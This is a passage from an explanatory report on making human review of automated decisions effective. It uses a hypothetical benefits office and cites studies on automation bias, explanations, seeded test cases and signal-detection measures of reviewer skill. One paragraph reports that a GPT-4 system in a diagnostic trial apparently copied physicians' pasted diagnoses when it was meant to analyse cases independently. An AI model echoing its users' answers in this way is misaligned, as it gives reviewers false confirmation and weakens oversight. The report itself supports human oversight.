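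A sensible first step for the benefits office is to ask officers which fact led them to overrule the system. If officers often mention an out-of-date payroll record, and their corrections are usually right, the office could add the record's date to the model. Angelova and colleagues recommend this approach for the information that high-skill judges use. It would improve the model but leave officers with fewer good reasons to overrule it. The remaining useful overrides would depend on things that are hard to put in a database, such as a claimant's explanation on the phone.

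## Setting up a review that can catch errors

An office that wants its officers to correct the model has to give them evidence that the model lacks. It also has to decide when officers see the model's output, how long they have to review it, and what happens if they disagree with it. European regulators have published lists of conditions for effective review. Researchers have tested some of these conditions, and a few popular ones worked less well than expected.

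### Evidence the model did not supply

Suppose an officer sees "stop payment" beside the payroll figure that led to it. If the payroll record is out of date, both the figure and the recommendation are wrong, and the officer could study them closely without noticing. A recent payslip from the claimant would quickly reveal the error.

In guidance from July 2025, the Dutch data protection regulator similarly says that human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The child-welfare studies support this, since hotline workers had the caller's account to compare with the score.

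Having such evidence is not always enough. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence. In one experiment, the treatment had no effect.

The timing of the evidence may matter too, because advice that arrives first can stop people from investigating, as in the model of Chen and colleagues. The benefits office could avoid this by asking for a payslip as soon as its model flags a claim, so that an officer has the payslip when opening the file. At the lower threshold, though, 490 of the 650 requests would go to people whose claims are in order, so the request should be short and should not delay their payments.

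### Judging before seeing the output

A common remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

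Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results from these last three designs, which they call cognitive forcing because the designs are meant to make people think.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
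| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must also have rejected more correct suggestions. Judging from the figures, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we can't conclude from this experiment that answering first works better than a short wait.

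Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. An office that chooses the screen its officers prefer might therefore pick one with which they catch fewer errors.

In *Who Goes First* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern among veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

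A later trial with physicians found no gain in overall accuracy from having them answer before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised their answers scored 82%. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. The three-point gap between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect gaps of about ten points or more. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

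*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders, either among 623 members of the public or among 153 primary care doctors. But when the AI went first, more participants were right only on cases where the AI was right. Their share rose by about 8 percentage points among the public, which was not statistically significant. The largest rise among doctors was 19 points, in the group that received written explanations.

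These results are compatible if judging first makes people defer less to all outputs, right or wrong. The effect on overall accuracy then depends on how many outputs are wrong. The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored about 87% on its own, well above the unaided physicians, so most resistance to it was probably a mistake. Reviewers also need to be able to reach a sound judgment on their own, and their inability to do so may be why judging first did not help in the heart-sound trial.

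In the benefits office, three quarters of the flags at the lower threshold are wrong. If judging first had the same effect there as the forcing designs had in the meal experiment, officers would correctly clear about 93 more of the 490 claims that are in order and wrongly clear about eight more of the 160 irregular ones. Even if clearing an irregular claim is nine times as bad as stopping one that is in order, the change would do more good than harm. With a system whose recommendations were 95% right, the same change would lose about five correct decisions for each error it prevented. Benefits officers may not behave like people looking at pictures of food, so the office should test this before relying on the numbers.

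If the model is a chatbot, the office should also keep the officer's provisional answer away from it. Everett and colleagues had physicians paste their answers into a system that was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when the physician answered first and 3% when the AI did. Some of this overlap seems to have come from the AI copying the physician, which makes such agreement weaker confirmation of a reviewer's answer.

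### Whether explanations help

Many systems give reasons for their answers. The EDPS's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025*, recommends a clear rationale so that operators can judge whether the logic is sound. This depends on people examining the rationale, but Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

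*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) describes a field experiment, led by researchers at Harvard Business School, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. Some evaluators had no AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the proposals came from a global health competition and 72 of the evaluators were experts.

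Evaluators using AI agreed with its recommendations about 19 percentage points more often than those working without it. Pan's *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* reports a further five-point increase when the AI also gave written reasons. That increase is less certain, because Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which describes a later version of the study, reports agreement of roughly 75% in both AI groups and 54% without AI.

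In that version, the reasons affected the quality of decisions more clearly. Recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the judgements of four experts, but adding reasons removed the improvement. When the AI explained why a proposal should be rejected, evaluators became more willing to reject it, even if the experts wanted to advance it. The experts' judgements are an imperfect standard, since nobody yet knew which proposals would succeed.

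Explaining an AI's recommendation can also have no effect on what people do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 cases each. For some cases, the doctors saw either what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with a list of the patient details that had most influenced the AI.

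The AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. For the other drug, the explanation made no difference to the shift. Some doctors commented that the details on the list made no physiological sense. What doctors said about the usefulness of the explanations also didn't predict how closely they followed the AI, so an office can't find out whether explanations affect its officers by asking them. The experiment measured the AI's influence on doses, not their accuracy, because there is no agreed correct dose for such patients.

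In the dermatology study, written explanations increased the effect of the AI's advice on the public's accuracy, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the AI was right, accuracy rose from people's first answers by 13.4 points with an explanation and 8.6 points with a bare answer. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 points with a bare answer. Doctors improved most with the bare answer, although its advantage over written explanations was not significant. Wrong advice hardly reduced doctors' accuracy, but this is weak evidence that they resisted it, because their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI and so had little room to get worse.

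However, in a study of radiology cases, Spitzer (2026) found that physicians did 7.2% better with an AI's step-by-step reasoning than with its answer alone, and 9.7% better than with a list of possible diagnoses. The reasoning seemed to help them identify and correct the AI's errors.

An explanation is most likely to help when it makes checking an answer faster than redoing the task. A full review of a claim takes the benefits office twenty minutes. If the system displays "the March payslip shows €1,450 and the form shows €1,150", an officer can compare the two documents in two minutes. If it displays "this claim fits a pattern of undeclared income", the officer has no specific documents to compare and would need the full twenty minutes to check it. Similarly, a radiologist can look for each feature mentioned in step-by-step reasoning, while an evaluator has no quick way to test a paragraph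 about a start-up's prospects. This difference may explain why the two studies reached different results, although neither tested it.

An explanation can mislead even when a reviewer can check it. The system may correctly report that the payslip shows €1,450, but the claimant may have reported the change in a letter that the system never received. Chen and colleagues also show that, in their model, making advice easier to interpret can make decisions worse.

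Some reviewers will avoid explanations. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people reviewed real loan requests with an AI's help. They often chose not to see why the AI had rated one borrower as riskier, even though the explanation could have revealed the influence of race or gender. They skipped it most often when their bonuses depended on repayment. Officers who are rewarded for saving money may likewise have little interest in how a model produces those savings.

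### Highlighting evidence instead of giving an answer

The system could also point to the important facts in a file and leave the conclusion to the officer. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models a person who can take in only a few facts about each case. The algorithm processes the whole file and selects which facts to show, favouring those that are surprising for that case. Unlike a chatbot writing a summary, which might invent facts, the algorithm can show only facts already in the file.

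In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing up to ten facts to show for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. Because some true facts mislead more than they inform, showing ten well-chosen facts also led to less error than showing all 43.

People differ in how they read such a display. One officer may take the highlighted facts at face value, while another may reason that the system would also have shown any problem it found with the payslip. A display designed for the second officer can work extremely badly for the first, so Guo and Spiess recommend designing for people who take the facts at face value.

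The simulation used mathematical models of readers, so it does not show how officers would behave. Highlights can also anchor people, as in the aneurysm study, where marks on harmless features misled inexperienced readers. The benefits office could reduce this risk by also highlighting facts in the claimant's favour, such as "payroll record last updated five months ago", and by keeping the full file one click away.

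### Time and staffing

Reviewing the office's 650 monthly flags takes 65 hours a month at six minutes each, or about 5.4 hours at 30 seconds each.

| Time per flag | Hours a month | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5.4 | Read the recommendation and notice a blank field or an absurd figure |
| 6 minutes | 65 | Form a view from the claim and payslip, look at the output, check the fact behind it and write down the reason |
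| 20 minutes | 217 | All of the above, plus phoning the claimant or employer |

An officer cannot even open the payslip in thirty seconds. An office with only 5.4 hours for review should not have an officer sign all 650 payment stops. It could fully review 16 claims instead, leave the other payments running and describe its process honestly. If that would let through too many irregular claims, the office needs more staff or a better model.

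With 65 hours, the office can either give every flag six minutes or move to the higher threshold and give nearly all of the 198 flags it produces the full twenty. The shorter check covers more irregular claims, but it will miss errors that only a phone call can reveal. With 100 hours, the office could check every flag for six minutes and spend another 14 minutes on each of the 150 claims that remain doubtful.

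Over 20 working days, the six-minute check comes to about 33 claims a day, or just over three hours of review. One officer could do this alongside other work. Twenty-minute reviews would take nearly 11 hours a day, so two officers would spend most of their time on them. Judging first may add to these times. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute to cases that took around ten minutes, although the difference was statistically significant only after they excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions.

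The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says reviewers need a manageable caseload (*Human review*). The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) goes further, with a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. Neither regulator says how many minutes a review should take, and the right number depends on what a reviewer has to open and read. A manager can find it by timing a few experienced officers who know that some of the outputs are wrong.

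Adding staff can't make up for every system's faults. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm should be fixed before it is used. A system that is wrong in three quarters of its flags may be acceptable for choosing whom to phone, but it is much harder to defend if every flag will stop a payment unless an officer intervenes.

### Authority to disagree

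An officer who finds an error must be able to change the outcome. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which in 2020 used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change the algorithm.

Formal power to overrule a system may not be enough. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid using that power because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS paper, lists the ability to act without fear of repercussions among the conditions for effective oversight. The ICO says that reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and that job descriptions should reflect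 this.

The evidence for removing penalties for overrides is mostly indirect. Judges in Kentucky became more lenient when a recommendation shielded them from blame, and a mathematical model predicts that extra blame for disagreeing makes people follow bad advice. No experiment cited here compares offices that punish overrides with offices that don't.

Even an awkward conversation can be a penalty. If a supervisor looks only at overrides that went wrong, officers will soon learn to agree with the system. The supervisor should review the same share of approvals as of overrides, and treat an officer who wrongly accepted "stop payment" no more leniently than one who wrongly rejected it. Officers also need a way to report a fault that affects many claims. The EDPS recommends giving operators authority to pause the whole system without reprisal. The ICO suggests a manual fallback. Without one,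 few officers would dare to pause the system.

### Training that includes wrong outputs

General training on AI gives reviewers limited protection against a system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all received AI training. After statistical adjustment, those who saw recommendations containing errors scored 14 percentage points lower than those who saw error-free ones. A general warning also did little to protect the students in Skitka's flight experiment.

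The EDPS recommends training on automation bias and exercises based on known failures. The Colorado child-welfare workers did similar exercises, but their trial did not test the effect of those exercises separately.

Good exercises for the benefits office would use claims its own model got wrong, such as one with an out-of-date payroll record. Officers should work through them without knowing which outputs are wrong, and then learn the answers. The exercises should also include plenty of correct outputs, or officers may simply learn to disagree with the model. The model's typical errors may change when the model does, so the EDPS recommends reassessing the oversight process after every update.

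Warning reviewers while they are making a decision may work better than training them months earlier. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had added serious errors to three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

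The trial can't show whether the general figure or the traffic light made the difference. Other models may also find planted errors more easily than real ones, especially if all the models tend to make the same mistakes. A green light on a wrong recommendation could then make things worse.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Many offices ask officers to explain only their overrides. The ICO's list includes a log of overrides "including the reasons why", but also a record of reviewers' decisions more generally. Explanations of overrides give the office useful information about the model's errors, but requiring them only for overrides makes agreeing quicker, which matters to an officer with 30 files left and an hour to go.

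The simplest correction is to require officers to write one sentence for every decision, naming the fact that supports it. "Payslip matches form, payroll record from January" would do for an override, and "claimant confirmed second job by phone" for a stop. The sentence should refer to something the officer checked, because otherwise officers can paste in the system's explanation. If each sentence takes 30 seconds to write, 650 of them take 5.4 hours a month, which is all the time available if each review is limited to 30 seconds.

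The argument for asking for reasons on both sides rests on incentives, and none of the experiments described here isolates the effect of doing so. Officers may also start to write stock phrases after a few weeks. Even so, a claimant who appeals will be better off with a stated fact than with a ticked box.

### A second reviewer for grave decisions

The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, with a documented way to resolve disagreements. Independence is essential because pairs who shared responsibility did no better than individuals in Skitka's study, and judging separately worked better than advice in tests by Berger and colleagues.

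Suppose that officers review the 650 flagged claims and correctly clear 60% of those that are in order, but wrongly clear 10% of the irregular ones. They will propose to stop payment on 340 claims, of which 196 are in order and 144 are irregular. A second officer with the same skill, who can't see the first officer's conclusion, reviews these 340 claims. If their errors are independent and a stop requires both to agree, the second review prevents about 118 of the 196 wrongful stops and lets through about 14 more irregular claims. At six minutes per claim, the second review takes 34 hours a month.

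This trade-off is worthwhile for an office that considers the two mistakes equally bad. An office that considers a miss nine times as bad as the other mistake would be slightly worse off, and should send disagreements to a third officer instead of letting either reviewer veto a stop. The benefit will also be smaller if both officers misread the same kinds of file. If the second officer sees the first one's signature and just signs below it, the office will gain very little from the 34 hours spent.

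### A checklist for the designer

In this checklist, "experiment" means that researchers compared people working with and without the measure, or something close to it.

| Condition | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The officer has evidence that the model did not use | Reasoning, supported by field studies in child welfare |
| That evidence is in the file before the output appears | Reasoning, supported by a mathematical model |
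| The officer records a provisional view first, out of the model's sight | Experiments: people defer less, but overall accuracy does not reliably improve |
| Any explanation names a fact that the officer can check quickly | Reasoning; experiments on explanations in general give mixed results |
| The screen highlights evidence for and against the claimant | Reasoning and a simulation |
| A warning appears when other models doubt the output | One experiment, with 72 physicians |
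| The time per case covers the checks that the office expects | Reasoning and a timed trial run |
| Officers can change the outcome or halt the system without penalty | Reasoning, supported by evidence from Kentucky |
| Training includes wrong outputs from the office's own model | Reasoning; an experiment shows that general AI training is not enough |
| Officers give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing | Reasoning |
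| A second officer judges grave decisions independently | Experiments on separate judging |

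## Measuring whether the review works

An office can meet every condition on a checklist for good review and still have officers who miss most of the errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of whether reviewers detect and correct wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap, but relying on them means assuming that review works if the right arrangements are in place. Tests can show whether it does, but they require people with research skills, and results from one setting may not apply to another. The benefits office can run simple versions of these tests with its own staff and claims.

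### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect. *Data Subject Rights*, guidance on automated decisions from the Abu Dhabi financial centre ADGM, recommends analysing how often reviewers accept or reject an output.

Suppose a skilled officer reviews the 650 flags from the lower threshold, of which 490 are wrong, and clears 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. That is 310 overrides, or 48% of the flags. Another officer who clears 310 flags at random, without opening a file, has the same override rate.

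| | Skilled officer | Random officer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 48% | 48% |
| Wrong flags cleared, out of 490 | 294 | 234 |
| Right flags cleared, out of 160 | 16 | 76 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 48% |
| False-override rate | 10% | 48% |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 95% | 75% |
| Cost if a miss is nine times as bad, in wrongful stops | 340 | 940 |

If the office stopped all 650 payments without review, the harm would be equal to 490 wrongful stops. The skilled officer reduces that harm by almost a third, while the random officer nearly doubles it.

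Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI governance software, suggests also checking how often overrides are correct. This helps, but the random officer still scores 75%, because 75% of the flags are wrong. The skilled officer's 95% is also misleading on its own, because it leaves out the 196 wrong flags that this officer let stand.

Kovrr also suggests comparing override rates between reviewers who see similar cases. A wide spread may mean that some of them are not really reviewing, but similar rates don't prove that everyone is. The two officers here have the same override rate, and so did the more and less skilled bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues.

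### Skill and willingness to overrule

A reviewer can have a low catch rate because they can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because they are reluctant to overrule the system. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker proposed applying it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024).

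The theory assumes that each file gives the officer some amount of evidence that the flag is wrong, and that the officer clears the flag when this evidence exceeds a personal cut-off. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for two measures. In terms of the catch rate and false-override rate, they are:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-override rate)]

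Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, 60% of the curve lies below 0.25, and 10% lies below −1.28. The skilled officer therefore has a sensitivity, d', of about 1.5 and a criterion, c, of about 0.5. The random officer has a d' of 0 and a c close to 0.

Sensitivity measures how well the officer can tell wrong flags from right ones. At 0, the officer can't tell them apart. At 1.5, an officer with a neutral cut-off would judge about 78% of each kind correctly. The criterion measures how much evidence the officer needs before overruling the system. A positive value means the officer leans towards leaving flags in place. Some researchers reverse the sign, so an office should check which definition a study uses before comparing results.

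The best criterion depends on the costs of mistakes and on how often the system is wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for it. If correct decisions cost nothing, the officer should clear a flag when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with a wrong flag as with a right one, where

β = (right flags / wrong flags) × (cost of clearing a right flag / cost of leaving a wrong one)

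If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful stop, β is (160 / 490) × 9, or 2.9. The best criterion is the natural logarithm of β divided by d', which is 0.70 for the skilled officer. The officer's actual criterion of 0.5 is close to that.

If a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a miss, β is 0.08 and the best criterion is −1.6. The same officer should then clear 99% of the wrong flags, even though this also means clearing about 81% of the right ones. The officer already has the skill to do this, so the office should change its instructions before it pays for more training.

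Berger and colleagues used the same measures to explain why people made poor use of AI advice. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People with advice could have matched separate judging just by accepting more of the AI's answers. To match it with book reviews, where people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, they would have had to become much better at telling good advice from bad.

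The formulas don't work if an officer catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total. An officer who catches ten errors out of ten then has a catch rate of 10.5 / 11, or 95%.

### Time per case and records opened

The office's software can record how long each decision takes and which documents the officer opens. If nobody can compare a payslip with a form in less than a minute, a decision made in 15 seconds did not involve that comparison. The office should count these decisions instead of relying on the average. An officer who spends 15 seconds on each of 20 decisions and 18 minutes on each of 10 others averages about six minutes per decision, which looks like careful work.

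It should also separate review times by outcome. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another with a click because of a low score. Benefits officers might similarly spend ten minutes on each claim they clear and a few seconds on each payment they stop.

Logs can rule out a proper review but can't confirm one, because officers may open records without taking them in. If managers reward longer review times, officers may leave more files open.

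### Seeded cases

A seeded case has a known right answer, so it can show whether the reviewer catches errors. The benefits office could take old claims it has thoroughly investigated, change the names and dates, and put them in the queue with a flag. Some of the flags should be right, because otherwise an officer who cleared everything would get a perfect score.

The 95% margin of error for a rate r measured on n cases is roughly

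1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

With a catch rate of 60%, 50 wrongly flagged cases give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and 200 give about 7. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. If five officers split the 50 cases evenly, each sees ten and the margin for an individual officer is about 30 points, so the office should not rank officers on one month's results.

To keep the usual mix of flags, the office could add 17 rightly flagged cases to the 50 wrongly flagged ones. At six minutes each, the 67 cases would take officers less than seven hours a month. Measuring the false-override rate would take longer, because even three months of rightly flagged cases would leave a margin of about 8 percentage points around a rate of 10%.

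A seeded case must never affect a real person. The cases should have invented claimants and bank details, and the payment software should reject them. If an officer phones the claimant, a colleague with a script should answer. Once the officer decides, the screen can show that the case was a test and what the right answer was. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the test cases and check each day that none has gone beyond the review. The office also needs to keep these cases out of its fraud statistics and the model's training data. Officers should know that the office uses seeded cases, but they must not dismiss a strange file because it might be one.

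### What airports have learned

Many airports use seeded cases to test the people who search for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this also gives screeners practice and feedback they would rarely get otherwise, because real threats are so uncommon. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few of the fake threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

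Screeners at the European airport in the study detected 88% of the fake threats. But when 51 of them rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about 34% of the fake-threat images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

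Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overstates how well screeners find real threats. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more fake threats also do better in a certification test. The benefits office could check its seeded cases by mixing them with real claims and asking experienced officers to pick out the fakes.

Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare because they become less inclined to report one, and projecting fake threats is partly meant to counter this. If an officer reviews 650 recommendations a month and 2% are wrong, 13 will be errors. Adding 50 seeded errors raises the share of wrong recommendations to 9%. Officers may then catch more of the real errors, but the office can't assume they will keep doing so if it stops seeding.

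The score also depends on which errors the office chooses. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that commercial software had wrongly matched. Reviewers caught about 91% of the false matches from the software's least strict setting and 79% of those from the strictest, and their d' fell from 1.81 to 1.24. At the strictest setting, d' ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across products that were about equally accurate.

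A stricter system makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can be harder to spot. If the benefits office improves its model but keeps using the old seeded cases, it may overestimate how many of the new model's errors its officers catch, so it should replace those cases with errors from the new model. Reviewers in the face study did not see the software's answers, so anchoring on those answers might lower catch rates further in practice.

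### Blind second review

Seeded cases are artificial, so the office also needs to check real decisions. A second officer can review a random sample of them without seeing the model's output or the first officer's decision. The sample has to include cases where the first officer agreed with the model, because any model errors that officer missed are among them.

The skilled officer stopped 340 payments, 196 of them wrongly, and cleared 310 claims, 294 of them correctly. If the office found the truth for a random sample from each group, it would learn that about 58% of the stops were wrong and 95% of the clearances were right. Applying these shares to the totals gives 490 wrong flags (196 + 294), of which the officer caught 294, a catch rate of 60%.

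The second officer makes mistakes too. If the first officer stopped 100 payments, about 58 of those stops would be wrong, but an equally skilled second officer would dispute only about 39 of the 100, and fewer if both misread the same kinds of file. The office should therefore investigate some of the cases on which the officers agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Sixty full investigations a month, at twenty minutes each, would take 20 hours.

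### Outcomes with and without review

Catching errors matters because it prevents harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The benefits office could compare wrongful stops and unrecovered overpayments between claims that an officer reviewed and claims that no one reviewed.

This comparison is misleading if officers get the harder claims, as they do when the model handles the easy ones. A fairer comparison uses claims just on either side of the cut-off for review, much as Albright compared defendants with 13 and 14 points. If the office reviews claims above 0.20 and pays the rest automatically, claims at 0.19 and 0.21 should be very similar. However, the result applies only near the cut-off and is weak evidence about claims at 0.80.

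The choice of outcome can also bias the comparison. Successful appeals are easy to count, but many people who wrongly lose money may never appeal. An officer who explains the decision well might prompt more appeals, which would make reviewed claims look worse.

### Random assignment

Random assignment solves the problem of unequal cases. An office can test whether the model's output helps officers by randomly choosing the cases in which they see it, as the court in the Wisconsin pretrial trial did. To find out whether officers improve on the model, the office instead has to randomly choose which cases they review.

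If the office has promised that an officer will check every payment stop, it can't leave half of them unchecked, but it can randomly give some flagged claims the six-minute review and others the twenty-minute one. With the skilled officer, about 30% of flagged claims end in a wrongful stop. Around 290 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%, and the office gets enough flags for both groups in less than a month. Detecting a fall to 27% would take about 3,500 claims in each group, or 11 months of flags.

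The office also has to find out the truth about the claims in both groups, which may cost more than the extra review time. The trial can't show why the longer review helped. Officers may also carry habits from one kind of review into the other. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that changes to the system or its staff raise the question of when to test again. A small trial after a major model update would be more useful than relying on an old result.

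### Too much trust or trust in the wrong cases

Researchers usually say that someone over-relies on AI if they accept a wrong recommendation and under-relies if they reject a right one. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition mixes up two problems. A person may follow the AI too often overall, or follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

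In a hypothetical example, an officer records a view of each claim before seeing the model's answer, and the officer and the model disagree on 100 claims. The model is right more often when the payroll record is up to date.

| | Disagreements | Model right | Officer follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll record up to date | 60 | 80% | 50 |
| Payroll record out of date | 40 | 20% | 20 |

The officer's reliance level is 70%, the share of disagreements in which they follow the model. Guo and colleagues compare the result with what a perfectly rational person could achieve using the same information:

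| Policy | Expected right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keep the officer's first view | 44 |
| Always follow the model | 56 |
| What the officer did | 62 |
| Follow the model 70 times, in the best cases | 74 |
| Follow the model only when the record is up to date | 80 |

The baseline is 56 right decisions, the result of the better of the two simplest policies. The benchmark is the best possible result, 80, so judging case by case could add up to 24 right decisions. The officer loses 6 of these by following the model too often (80 − 74), which is a reliance loss of 25%. The officer loses another 12 by following it in the wrong cases (74 − 62), a discrimination loss of 50%.

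Showing the date of the payroll record beside the model's answer would probably help more than telling the officer to trust the model less. A manager using the usual definition might give that advice because the officer accepts 26 wrong answers and rejects 12 right ones. But even the ideal reliance level would recover only six of the 18 lost decisions unless the officer also got better at choosing which answers to accept.

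Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people used AI advice to answer questions from a US law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. Participants did follow it slightly too often, but this reduced their performance only a little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on predicting rearrest, people who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss (from following the AI too often or too rarely) but a slightly higher discrimination loss (from following it in the wrong cases). This may help explain why judging first makes people defer less without reliably improving their accuracy.

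The method requires the officer's first view, the true answer and a final decision that matches one of the two. It can also set an impossible standard if it treats every file as unique, because the benchmark then relies on hindsight. Guo and colleagues suggest grouping similar cases and testing the groups on data held back from the analysis. The two losses are not fully separate in practice, since a change meant to reduce one will probably affect the other.

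### A monthly report

A monthly report is realistic for a small office if it draws on work staff already do. Monthly reviews have a precedent in hiring. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO expects employers that use automated decisions to review them for bias every month. The limits below are examples for an office that considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrongful stop. An office should set its own limits before it sees its first results.

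| Figure | Where it comes from | When to redesign the review |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions too fast for the required checks | Logs, with stops and clearances separate | More than 5% of either |
| Catch rate | Seeded cases from the last three months | The whole margin of error is below 50% |
| Catch rate divided by false-override rate | The same seeded cases | Below 2.9 |
| Share of stops that were wrong | Blind second review, with full investigations | Clearly higher than in the previous quarter |
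| Catch rate for different groups of claimants | Seeded cases and second reviews, pooled over a year | A gap too large to be chance |
| Seeded cases that affected a real person | The list of seeded cases | Any |

At the limit of 2.9, reviewing flags does as much harm as stopping every flagged payment. The skilled officer's ratio is 6 and the random officer's is 1. An office that considers a wrongful stop four times as bad as a miss should instead compare its review with paying every flagged claim. In that office, paying them all would do less harm than the skilled officer's review under the present criterion.

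Monthly figures vary by chance, so the report combines three months of results. If the catch rate on 50 seeded errors falls from 60% one month to 50% the next, the drop may be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 19 points. A model update should start a new series, since including results from the old model could hide a sudden drop.

The right redesign depends on which figure is bad. Very fast decisions suggest that officers have too many cases or that nobody expects them to check. If d' is low, officers need better evidence or more practice with the model's errors. If d' is good but the criterion doesn't suit how serious each kind of error is, managers should look at their instructions and at how they treat officers who disagree with the system. The report should go to the official responsible for the threshold, who needs the power to suspend payment stops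 while the office fixes the review.

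## Signs of a rubber stamp in deployed systems

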